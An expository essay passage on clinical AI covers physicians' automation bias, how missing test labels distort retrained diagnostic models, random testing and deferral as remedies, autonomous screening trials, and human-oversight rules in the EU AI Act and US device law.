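Doctors might learn from experience in a clinic that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with two online experiments involving 223 physicians in total. Each physician imagined treating 60 patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the classification was meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and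 immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both types of patient | **50** | **0** |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
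| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | **70** | **68** |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | **51** | **47** |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the classification look right. Because they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. They could have seen that the drug worked equally well in both groups only by comparing the treated patients in each. Doctors who mostly test people they already suspect of having a disease collect similarly skewed evidence about who has it.

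The drug in the second experiment had no effect, but physicians still rated it as moderately effective. However, the task was to choose a treatment, not to make a diagnosis, and it left out nearly everything a clinician normally adds. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the classification, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to real decisions.

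The results of these trials may reflect the effect of wrong information in general rather than automation bias. A doctor who follows a chatbot's mistake might have followed the same mistake in a colleague's letter. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* supports this explanation with an X-ray experiment in which all the physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. To separate the two explanations, Qazi and colleagues would have needed another group that received the same errors from a human.

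The patient suffers the same harm whether doctors trust AI too much or trust all advice too much, but the remedy differs. If doctors accept wrong advice from anyone, teaching them to distrust AI in particular will achieve little. Human and machine advice may still differ in practice. The X-ray researchers point out that doctors usually consult a colleague after forming a first impression, and then discuss the case. One faulty model can also mislead every doctor in a hospital, which one mistaken colleague is unlikely to do.

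### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians can also override a model's correct predictions. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images, first alone and then, three months later, with the predictions of a model that was 95% accurate.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model | Accepted the model's answer when their first diagnosis differed |
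|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 66% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | **93.8%** | 84% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 80% |

Everyone improved, but the professors started well ahead of the senior residents and finished behind them, probably because the professors rejected more of the model's correct answers. They had only the image the model had used, so they could not consider symptoms or earlier tests. The study also included only images on which two experts agreed, which may have excluded the cases where a professor's judgement would have been most useful. The hotline workers' overrides worked better in part because the workers had information that the program lacked.

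Other studies also show that clinicians can rely on a system too much or too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found excessive reliance or related biases in ten of them. It also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make a mistake. Clinicians' stated trust in a system is a poor guide to which error they are making. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

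### Certainty cues and responsibility

Ideally, a reviewer would become more careful only when the advice is likely to be wrong. With the autism tool described in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the tool's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy. The developers are changing the tool to show how certain the model is about each suggestion. The reliability of that information depends on the labels used to train the model. A model trained on recorded diagnoses may be very certain that someone like the driver is healthy, and seeing that certainty would encourage his GP to accept the low score.

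Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied who was responsible for the result. They randomly assigned physicians in China to four groups and analysed the answers of 96, 24 per group. For each of ten vignettes adapted from the national licensing examination, the physicians gave a first diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning, and could then revise their own.

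Three of the groups each read a different statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and saw reminders of it during the task. The first gave full responsibility to one party, the second split it equally, and the third, a "dynamic" version, tied it to points where the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group read no statement.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
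|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% |
| Full | 59.6% |
| Equal | 49.6% |
| Dynamic | **71.7%** |

The dynamic version raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 20.7. Physicians' confidence in that group also matched their accuracy more closely. Splitting responsibility equally seemed to lower accuracy, though that difference could be due to chance, and it clearly made physicians' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Liu and Wu specified their outcomes and analyses in advance, but the groups were small. They also did not compare correct advice with deliberately faulty advice, so the result doesn't show that the reminders protect against automation bias.

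The design is also less useful when a model shares its reviewers' blind spots. When a physician's first diagnosis matched ChatGPT's, the program moved straight to the next case. If the driver's GP has already decided that he only has a bad back, a low diabetes score will fit her diagnosis, and she will get no prompt to order the blood test.

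## Low scores, withheld tests and retraining

A clinic may run a classifier over its whole patient list and have staff review only the people who score above a threshold. Anyone below it gets no review, test or label. Staff discover a false alarm within days, when a blood test comes back normal. A missed case looks like a healthy patient until something else leads a doctor to diagnose it, perhaps years later. Reviewing the flagged patients more carefully doesn't help staff find these missed cases.

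### How a low estimate becomes zero

In the earlier example, 10% of each group had diabetes, but because of unequal recording the model estimated the risk at 16% in group A and 4% in group B. Suppose the clinic now tests everyone with an estimated risk above 5%, and its GPs trust the model enough to order no other tests. The new cohort again has 1,000 people and 100 cases in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
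|---|---|---|
| First model's estimate of risk | 16% | 4% |
| People tested in the new cohort | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cases recorded | 100 | 0 |
| Retrained model's estimate of risk | 10% | **0%** |
| True risk | 10% | **10%** |

If the team retrains on the new cohort and counts untested patients as negative, the estimate for group A becomes correct and the estimate for group B drops to zero. Dividing by c can't repair this, because zero divided by c is still zero. Inverse-probability weighting can't either, because group B has no labelled patients to weight. A model trained only on tested patients would have to extrapolate from group A to group B, which would give the right answer here only because the two groups happen to have the same risk.

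Measured accuracy would improve. For a model that scores everyone in group A above everyone in group B, the observed AUC rises from 0.66 on the original records to 0.76 on the new ones, while the true AUC is still 0.50. Keeping the old records in the training file only slows the decline in group B's recorded case rate. With both cohorts, group B has 20 recorded cases among 2,000 people, or 1%, and after another round like this one it would have 20 among 3,000.

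In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) use "censoring" for cases where a system never collects labels for some group because every new version of the model rejects that group. They simulated this with loans, where a lender sees repayment only from people it accepts, and they name disease screening as another field at risk. Their starting data contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants. In one setting, the system accepted 0.3% of that group over 12 rounds of lending and retraining, while a system with representative starting data accepted 59.8%. The observed AUC was 0.799 and the true AUC was 0.679.

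### Predictions that change the outcome

A low score can change the driver's record but not his blood sugar. A model that predicts a patient's future, however, can change that future. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer of them, so it reserves the therapy for those who a model predicts will live longest, the people with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

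Suppose, for example, that with treatment 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 50% of those with slow-growing ones survive six months. Without treatment, survival falls to 20% for fast-growing tumours and stays at 50% for slow-growing ones. If the groups are equally large, the new policy leads to 20 more deaths within six months per 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.66. Good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's outcome, so it was useless for making decisions.

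Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used 31,269 intensive care records to simulate a hospital retraining a model on outcomes that the model's predictions had influenced. In their scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The next version learns from that death as if the prediction had been right. False positives rose with each update while the AUC stayed stable. In a year-by-year test, a model that was never updated did better than one updated with these altered outcomes. Retraining only on the latest year, often good practice when patients or record systems change, was among the worst options. The effect was much weaker when the simulated doctors were sceptical of the model.

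Successful predictions can also spoil the data. When a warning leads to treatment that saves a patient, the record pairs dangerous signs with survival, and the next model trained on it underestimates the danger. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They assumed that 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared died because staff neglected them. After one retraining, with the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that one retraining lowered specificity by 9% to 39% across the versions of this scenario in the published study. This problem is smaller for diagnosis,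 since confirming that someone has diabetes doesn't remove it from the record.

These results all come from proofs or from simulations in which researchers decided how clinicians would respond. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a review of how to evaluate healthcare AI, also relies on a simulation for its point that acting on predictions erodes their validity. The loop therefore follows from the assumptions behind these results, but this evidence doesn't show how strong it is in a real clinic, where GPs still order tests for their own reasons.

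### Letting a score add tests but not cancel them

Those independent tests are worth protecting, and a clinic can do so with a rule that a high score may add a test but a low score may not cancel one that a clinician would have ordered. Suppose that, without the model, GPs would test 200 people in group B, more or less at random, and find 20 cases. Under the rule, the clinic tests these 200 as well as everyone in group A. The records then show diabetes in 10% of group A and 2% of group B. The recorded rate in group B doesn't fall to zero, and GPs still find as many cases there as they did before.

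It doesn't correct the model. Doctors have now recorded 120 of the 200 cases, so c is 0.6, and dividing by c gives group B a risk of 3.3%. That is slightly lower than the original 4%, because doctors did all the additional testing in group A.

The rule leads to 200 more tests than following the model alone. In this example the extra tests are worthwhile, because they find one case for every ten tests, the same yield as in group A. If the model were right about group B, most of them would be wasted. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors ordered many heart tests for people at very low risk, and a hospital that followed the rule strictly would continue all of that testing. Reducing such testing is one of the more attractive uses of a model, and it would also spare patients harm when the test is invasive.

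The rule is also easy to break by accident. If the laboratory can run only 1,000 tests, adding all of group A leaves no capacity for group B, so group B loses its tests without anyone deciding to withhold them. The clinic therefore has to reserve some capacity for tests that GPs order themselves. It is also hard to know what a GP "would have ordered" once she has seen the score, because automation bias can affect her decision. She can record her decision before the score appears, or the system can display only high scores, though a GP who knows this may take a blank screen as reassurance.

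Even if everyone follows the rule, 80 people in group B still have undiagnosed diabetes. The driver is one of them, because his GP wouldn't have ordered a test and his score gives her no reason to.

### Testing low scorers at random

To learn about people like him, the clinic has to test some low scorers whom nobody suspects of having the disease. If it tests 200 randomly chosen members of the new group B, it will find about 20 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 14% for the group's rate. Even the lower end is above the 5% threshold, so by its own standard the clinic should test everyone in group B.

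If the team then counts the 800 untested people as negative, the retrained model will put the risk at 2%. Counting each tested person five times instead gives the correct 10%.

A much smaller sample could easily miss the problem. If the clinic tested only 1% of group B, it would test ten people and have a 35% chance of finding no cases. Problems in small groups are even harder to detect. If a group makes up 1% of low scorers and the clinic tests 1% of low scorers at random, only one low scorer in 10,000 will be both in that group and tested. In the setting described above, Chien and colleagues found that accepting 1% of rejected applicants at random raised the true AUC from 0.679 to 0.739, compared with 0.776 for the system that had representative data from the start. Favouring the applicants with the lowest scores helped slightly more in that setting, but in another it led the system to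 accept only 1.2% of the overlooked group, compared with 12.3% when every rejected applicant had the same chance of being accepted. A clinic could instead draw a fixed number of people to test from each of several groups, such as those who rarely visit.

How long a clinic should keep testing depends partly on how much it values future patients. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, analysed a population whose members all look alike and whose outcomes can be seen only after acceptance. Applied to testing, finding a case is worth 1 − c, a negative test is worth −c, and not testing is worth zero. (Here c is the loss from a negative test, not the labelling probability.) If future benefits count for less than present ones, the best policy is to stop testing permanently once the results are poor enough. The standard for continuing is lenient at first and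 becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. Stopping may be a reasonable decision, but the clinic will never find out if it was wrong. If the aim is the best average result over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of testing.

Some researchers have tested low scorers. In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022), patients at risk of stroke wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and it often comes and goes, so a single ECG may miss it. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that the monitors detected it in 48 of 633 patients whom a model had rated high-risk (about one in 13) and six of 370 whom it had rated low-risk (about one in 62). The low scores were fairly reliable, but the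 researchers could establish this only because they had monitored low scorers too.

### Consent, burden and invasive tests

Adam and colleagues argue that clinics would not accept randomisation, because doctors would lose trust in a model that treated two similar patients differently. Random invitations avoid part of this objection, since the clinic can leave the scores unchanged and draw the names separately. Chien and colleagues raise a more serious concern, that people chosen at random may undergo unnecessary medical tests. The clinic should therefore tell people in group B that it picked them by chance, that their results will help to check a model, and that they can refuse without affecting their care.

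Asking for consent can make an estimate less reliable. In the California porphyria study, only 12 of the 372 people contacted agreed to take part. If most of the 200 people in group B declined, those who accepted might be unusually worried or unusually healthy, and the 6% to 14% interval would no longer describe the group.

The burden of a diabetes test is small: a needle, a wait and sometimes a second test. As with porphyria, false positives matter more when the disease is rare. If a test is wrongly positive in 1% of healthy people, testing 200 people would produce about two false positives. It would also produce 20 true positives in group B, but only one in a group where 0.5% had the disease.

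Catheterizing patients at random to check a model would be hard to justify, because the procedure carries risks and most low scorers could gain nothing from it. A hospital can use a gentler test first, or compare shifts that test more with shifts that test less, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did. If the model advises against tests, the hospital can use the design of Corbin and colleagues and withhold that advice at random. Every patient tested as a result would be one whose doctor had already ordered the test.

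### Learning when to pass a case to a clinician

Random testing uses up tests on people who mostly turn out to be healthy. A more economical idea is to have the model identify the cases it is likely to get wrong and pass them to a person. In the simplest version, called rejection learning, the model abstains when it is unsure. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced learning to defer, which also takes the clinician's ability into account. Let h = 1 if the model hands a case over and h = 0 if it decides alone. Training then minimises the average of

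(1 − h) × loss(y, model's answer) + h × loss(y, clinician's answer)

A model trained this way may keep a difficult case if the clinician would do even worse, or hand over an easier one if she knows something the record doesn't contain.

Both terms require y, the patient's true disease status, which the clinic lacks for group B. The retrained model predicts that nobody in the group has diabetes, and its predictions always match the records. Its apparent error rate is zero, although it is wrong about 10% of the group, so there is no basis for handing any patient over. Plain abstention also fails, because the model's predictions are confident. A GP who correctly suspected diabetes in the driver but never tested him would count as wrong.

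De-Arteaga and colleagues consider existing methods of learning to defer "not directly applicable" to selective labels, because nobody can assess the human or the machine on the unlabelled cases. Methods designed for scarce data don't necessarily help. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) needed as few as 20 labelled examples from each expert, but they had the correct answer for every training image.

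*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) is a closer match. In it, a system receives human feedback only on the cases it defers, and after a delay, so its choices about which cases to defer determine what it can learn. In the clinic, deferring a case would produce a label only if the GP ordered a blood test.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the selection bias as the criterion for deferral. The clinic would defer on patients of a kind that doctors seldom test, whatever their scores. It can identify these patients from its testing records without knowing who is ill, and they would include everyone in group B.

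Some abstentions are themselves informative. In *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, Masumura, Ohno and colleagues (2025) invited people attending health checks in Shimizu, Japan, to wear a heart monitor for a week. All the participants gave written consent and wore the monitor regardless of the model's output. The model worked only on ECGs with a normal rhythm, so it gave no rating to 22 of the 362 people analysed.

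| Model's rating | People monitored | Atrial fibrillation found |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 239 | 2 (0.8%) |
| Moderate risk | 36 | 1 (2.8%) |
| High risk | 65 | 3 (4.6%) |
| No rating | 22 | **5 (22.7%)** |

A clinic that monitored only people rated moderate or high would have found four of the 11 cases. Monitoring the 22 people without a rating as well would have brought the total to nine. The numbers are small, but they show the danger of software that treats "no score" as a low score.

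### What a hospital should record

Both random testing and deferral depend on information that an ordinary patient record may not contain.

| What to record | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| The score, the inputs, the threshold and the model version | To reproduce the score and compare other models on the same patient |
| Whether a clinician saw the score, and whether she had already decided | To separate her own judgement from the model's influence |
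| Who had a test, and the result, including normal results | To distinguish a negative from a blank |
| Why the test took place: symptoms, a high score, routine care or a random draw | To know which patients the results represent |
| The chance of selection in any random draw | To weight the results correctly |
| Invitations that patients declined, and tests that clinicians considered but did not order | To look for patterns among the people still untested |

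Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs for retraining: giving the new model data on whose care a prediction had changed, or leaving those patients out. Both require a record of which patients the predictions affected, and neither restored the lost specificity. Without such a record, the hospital can never separate affected from unaffected patients in its data. Scotland's health service has already faced a version of this problem with *SPARRA*, its model for predicting emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that GPs could already see and act on the third version's scores when developers were preparing the fourth.

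Logs also allow fairer comparisons between models. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, researchers used stored prediction requests to run other hospitals' models on the same patients without installing those models. The EU AI Act requires logging and appropriate accuracy for high-risk systems, but logging alone doesn't make an accuracy figure correct. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most. When a hospital publishes an accuracy figure, it should therefore also publish the share of low-scoring patients it has tested.

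*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends an audit trail and a rollback plan for every update, and retraining only after someone has investigated why performance changed. In the two-group example, that investigation would start with the number of tests in group B. If recorded diabetes there has fallen to zero because testing has stopped, the clinic needs to resume blood tests before retraining the model.

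## Whether such systems should support or replace clinical judgement

A clinic could let its diabetes classifier send invitations for blood tests, or have a GP approve each one. It also has to decide whether anyone should review the patients the classifier leaves out.

### The case for support only

A clinic should know how often a classifier is wrong before letting it act alone, but it can't learn this from records for untested patients. As Balachandar and colleagues pointed out, all of those patients could have the disease, or none. A clinician who doubts a score can order a test, which the classifier can't do. And a patient whose diagnosis came years late deserves an explanation from someone responsible for the decision. On this view, classifiers should advise clinicians, who should make every decision.

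A clinic that has only its records cannot know the software's error rate, but it can learn more by testing patients at random. If it tests 300 randomly chosen low scorers and none has diabetes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of low scorers have it. Nobody knows the GPs' error rate either. The driver saw his GP twice while he had diabetes, and the practice has no count of the other patients it has missed in the same way. The unknown error rate is therefore a reason to measure both the software and the GPs. Until someone does, there is some reason to prefer the GPs, because different doctors miss different patients, while a single model repeats the same mistake in every clinic that uses it.

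Being able to order a test helps a GP only when she has a doubt to resolve, and the driver's GP had none. Requesting an HbA1c takes no clinical skill, and software can be set up to do it too. A GP's judgement matters more when the test is catheterization, because someone has to weigh the risk of the procedure and discuss it with the patient.

The claim about explanation is the hardest to answer. A GP may be unable to explain why the model gave a score of 0.12, but she can explain what she did about it. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff, Tobey and Char argue that the makers of autonomous diagnostic software should accept liability for harm when clinics use it as intended. That would give an injured patient someone to sue, though not necessarily someone who could explain what happened. But decision support doesn't guarantee an explanation either. If the driver's low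 score never appears on his GP's screen, she has made no decision to explain.

### The case for more autonomy

Supporters of autonomous classifiers argue that clinicians already miss a lot. In the hospital Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, doctors tested only 38% of the patients at highest risk of a blocked heart artery. Reviewing the patients a classifier flags also takes time that clinics don't have. In the Oregon porphyria study, about 22,000 patients scored as high as the known cases. At five minutes a chart, reading all their records would take one person about a year of full-time work.

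Having doctors review a model's output can also make results worse. In Yi and colleagues' ear experiment, no group of doctors working with the model was as accurate as the model alone, so a clinic that cared only about accuracy on those images would have done better without the doctors.

The best evidence for autonomous use comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, but treatment works well if it starts early, often before the patient notices symptoms. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye examinations, and many don't get them.

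Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the diagnostic system IDx-DR in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American clinics. Clinic staff without specialist eye training photographed each patient's eyes, and the software classified the patient as having more than mild retinopathy or not, without review by a clinician. A positive result meant the patient needed to see an eye specialist, and a negative result meant another screening in a year.

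The system found 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would find 87, miss 13 and needlessly send 84 of the others to a specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018.

The researchers could count the missed cases because everyone was supposed to have the reference test, whatever the software's result. The test consisted of more detailed eye images, which experts at a separate centre graded. Retinopathy is also visible in a photograph, so experts can label any patient who has been photographed, but they cannot tell the driver's blood sugar from his record.

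Autonomous screening can also reach people who would otherwise go without an examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the autonomous examination during a diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist were examined within six months. Much of this gain probably came from having the camera in the clinic. If a specialist had read the photographs remotely, nearly everyone might still have been examined, but they would have waited longer for the result.

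Neither trial would have helped the driver. Eye screening is for people who already have a diabetes diagnosis.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A larger trial tested a more limited kind of autonomy. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a system in which AI assigned each mammogram to either one or two radiologists, so a radiologist still read every one. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

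The researchers followed the women for about two years to find interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Combining these rates with the sensitivities gives the approximate number of cancers in the table.

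| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | **80.5%** | **73.8%** |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening detected more cancers in the AI-supported group without causing more false alarms. *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT Health, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis found the system also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the researchers think the results could justify using AI in screening, particularly where staff are short.

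Sensitivity rose because screening with AI found about 76 more cancers and about 11 fewer appeared later, though the second difference is small enough to be due to chance. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appear later, called interval cancers. Finding more at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. With 338 cancers found and interval cancers still at 93, it would have been 78.4%. Some of the additional cancers may have been dangerous ones caught early, and others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between them, or reveal a missed cancer that caused no symptoms in that time.

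Even so, follow-up let the researchers find missed cases without relying on the AI or the radiologists to revise their original assessments. The trial is good evidence that AI can reduce human review without an obvious loss of safety, but it doesn't show what would happen if no radiologist reviewed the images.

### Oversight as false assurance

Some critics think requiring human review can be worse than not requiring it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the requirement then makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors from the institution that bought it to the person operating it.

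Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* that hospitals shouldn't depend on clinicians to catch AI errors, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare mistakes.

A doctor's sign-off is an especially weak safeguard for low scores from a case-finding classifier. Suppose a GP has to sign off 200 low scores a week, and 1% of those patients have undiagnosed diabetes. She should reject two, but if she approves them all, she gets no sign that week that she was wrong. After a year she will have approved about 100 missed cases, all of which the clinic can truthfully report as reviewed by a doctor.

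The trials of faulty advice support this concern, but they don't show that all review fails. Hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, and Liu and Wu's reminders about responsibility raised physicians' accuracy. A hospital can therefore design and test its review process, as it can the model. It could have GPs record their own judgement before seeing a score, and secretly add patients with known test results to the queue. If the queue contained 50 people with diabetes and low scores, the hospital could count how many the GP would have tested. It would also need to include people without diabetes, since a GP who tests everyone would find all 50.

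The 50 should come from random testing. If they came from ordinary records, they would be people a doctor had already thought worth testing, and the exercise would overstate how well GPs find missed cases.

Green's own proposal is close to this reply. He wants agencies to provide evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it. Without that evidence, Green would hold back the algorithm, whereas a hospital with a long waiting list may prefer to start with untested oversight and improve it later.

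### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different medical decisions in mind. In eye screening, the software's error rate has been measured, because experts graded the patients' eyes whatever the software concluded. No such figure exists for undiagnosed diabetes, because only patients whose GPs order a blood test are checked. A clinic that tested a random sample of low scorers every year could largely answer the objection that nobody knows the error rate.

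People also disagree about how much harm a mistake does before someone corrects it. A false alarm lasts days, but a missed case can go uncorrected for years, and by then treatment can't always undo the damage.

The value of review depends on whether the clinician and the model make mistakes about different patients. In the earlier example, the GP added 20 cases if her choices were unrelated to the model's, but only two if she looked for the same signs. Reading every chart might be worthwhile if it adds 20 cases, but if it adds only two, the clinic would probably do better to spend the time on blood tests.

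The table applies these points to three decisions about diabetes.

| | Inviting someone for a blood test | Not testing someone | Making the final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the clinic learns of a mistake | The blood test is normal | Random testing, or symptoms years later | A repeat test, or a result that doesn't fit the patient |
| Whether it can undo the harm | Mostly, within days | Often not | Depends on the treatment |
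| What a clinician may know that the model doesn't | The patient had a test elsewhere | The patient is thirsty or looks ill | Another condition has distorted the result |

The case for letting software act without a clinician's approval is strongest when it invites patients for a test. A mistaken invitation takes up a patient's morning and leads to an unnecessary laboratory test. Approval by a GP would prevent few of these mistakes and would delay the other invitations. The case is weaker when the disease is rare or the test is invasive. Very few patients flagged for porphyria have it, so reading their charts first can spare many people an unnecessary test.

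The software can prevent a test by cancelling an HbA1c that a GP has ordered or, more often, by leaving a patient off the invitation list. Cancelling the test overrides a GP who may know about the patient's thirst, and it removes the result that would have shown whether the score was right. The rule that a low score may not cancel a clinician's test prevents this. But a clinic with 20,000 low scorers can't have a GP think carefully about whether to invite each one, so in practice the software will decide alone. Random testing protects these patients better than having a GP sign off each decision, because it can reveal how many of them are ill.

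Whether software should make the final diagnosis depends largely on the data it uses. A program that applies the standard criteria to two HbA1c results above 6.5% doesn't rely on incomplete labels, and it could safely alert the practice. A clinician should still check for anything that might have distorted the results, and someone has to tell the patient and discuss treatment. A program that diagnosed diabetes from age, weight and visits would replace the blood test as well as the doctor, and neither the eye trials nor the mammography trial supports that. Even IDx-DR doesn't start treatment. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, so its most independent decision is to let those who test negative wait a year for their next screening.

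### Human oversight in EU law

The EU AI Act classifies most diagnostic software as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that such software must meet the requirements of both the Act and medical device law.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's level of autonomy. Article 14 therefore doesn't ban autonomous use or require a clinician to approve every result.

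Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to organisations that use the system, including hospitals. Their duties include following the developer's instructions, monitoring the system and keeping logs (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In a survey the paper cites, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

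As of 5 December 2026, neither article applies to medical devices yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It moved the start date for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Guides that give August 2026 as the deadline for hospitals, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, are out of date on this point.

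The duties may also change before 2028. Under a new Article 2(13) of the AI Act, the European Commission can limit some requirements where product law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. It can limit Article 14, which requires developers to make oversight possible, but not Article 26, so a hospital could still have to appoint competent overseers even if device law had replaced the developer's duty.

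A separate reform of device law could remove both duties. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, where Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned against this move (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). The reform is not yet law, and the European Parliament plans to vote on it in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

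### Independent review in US law

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the software's reasoning helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device at all. Under section 360j(o) of title 21 of the US Code, decision support software is not a device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not process a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
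- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a condition for exemption counts as a device, which the FDA can still authorise, as it did with IDx-DR. If the FDA finds that exempt decision support software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, it can also bring that software back under device rules after publishing its evidence and inviting comments.

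The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. Under this guidance, a model that reads ECGs is always a device, while one that uses recorded blood results and diagnoses might not be. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device, so a classifier that invited people for blood tests without involving a GP would probably count as one. A sepsis alarm would probably also count, because staff have too little time to review the basis for it.

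The FDA interprets the law as exempting software from device rules if it offers options, but not if it gives a single specific answer. However, the agency doesn't intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption.

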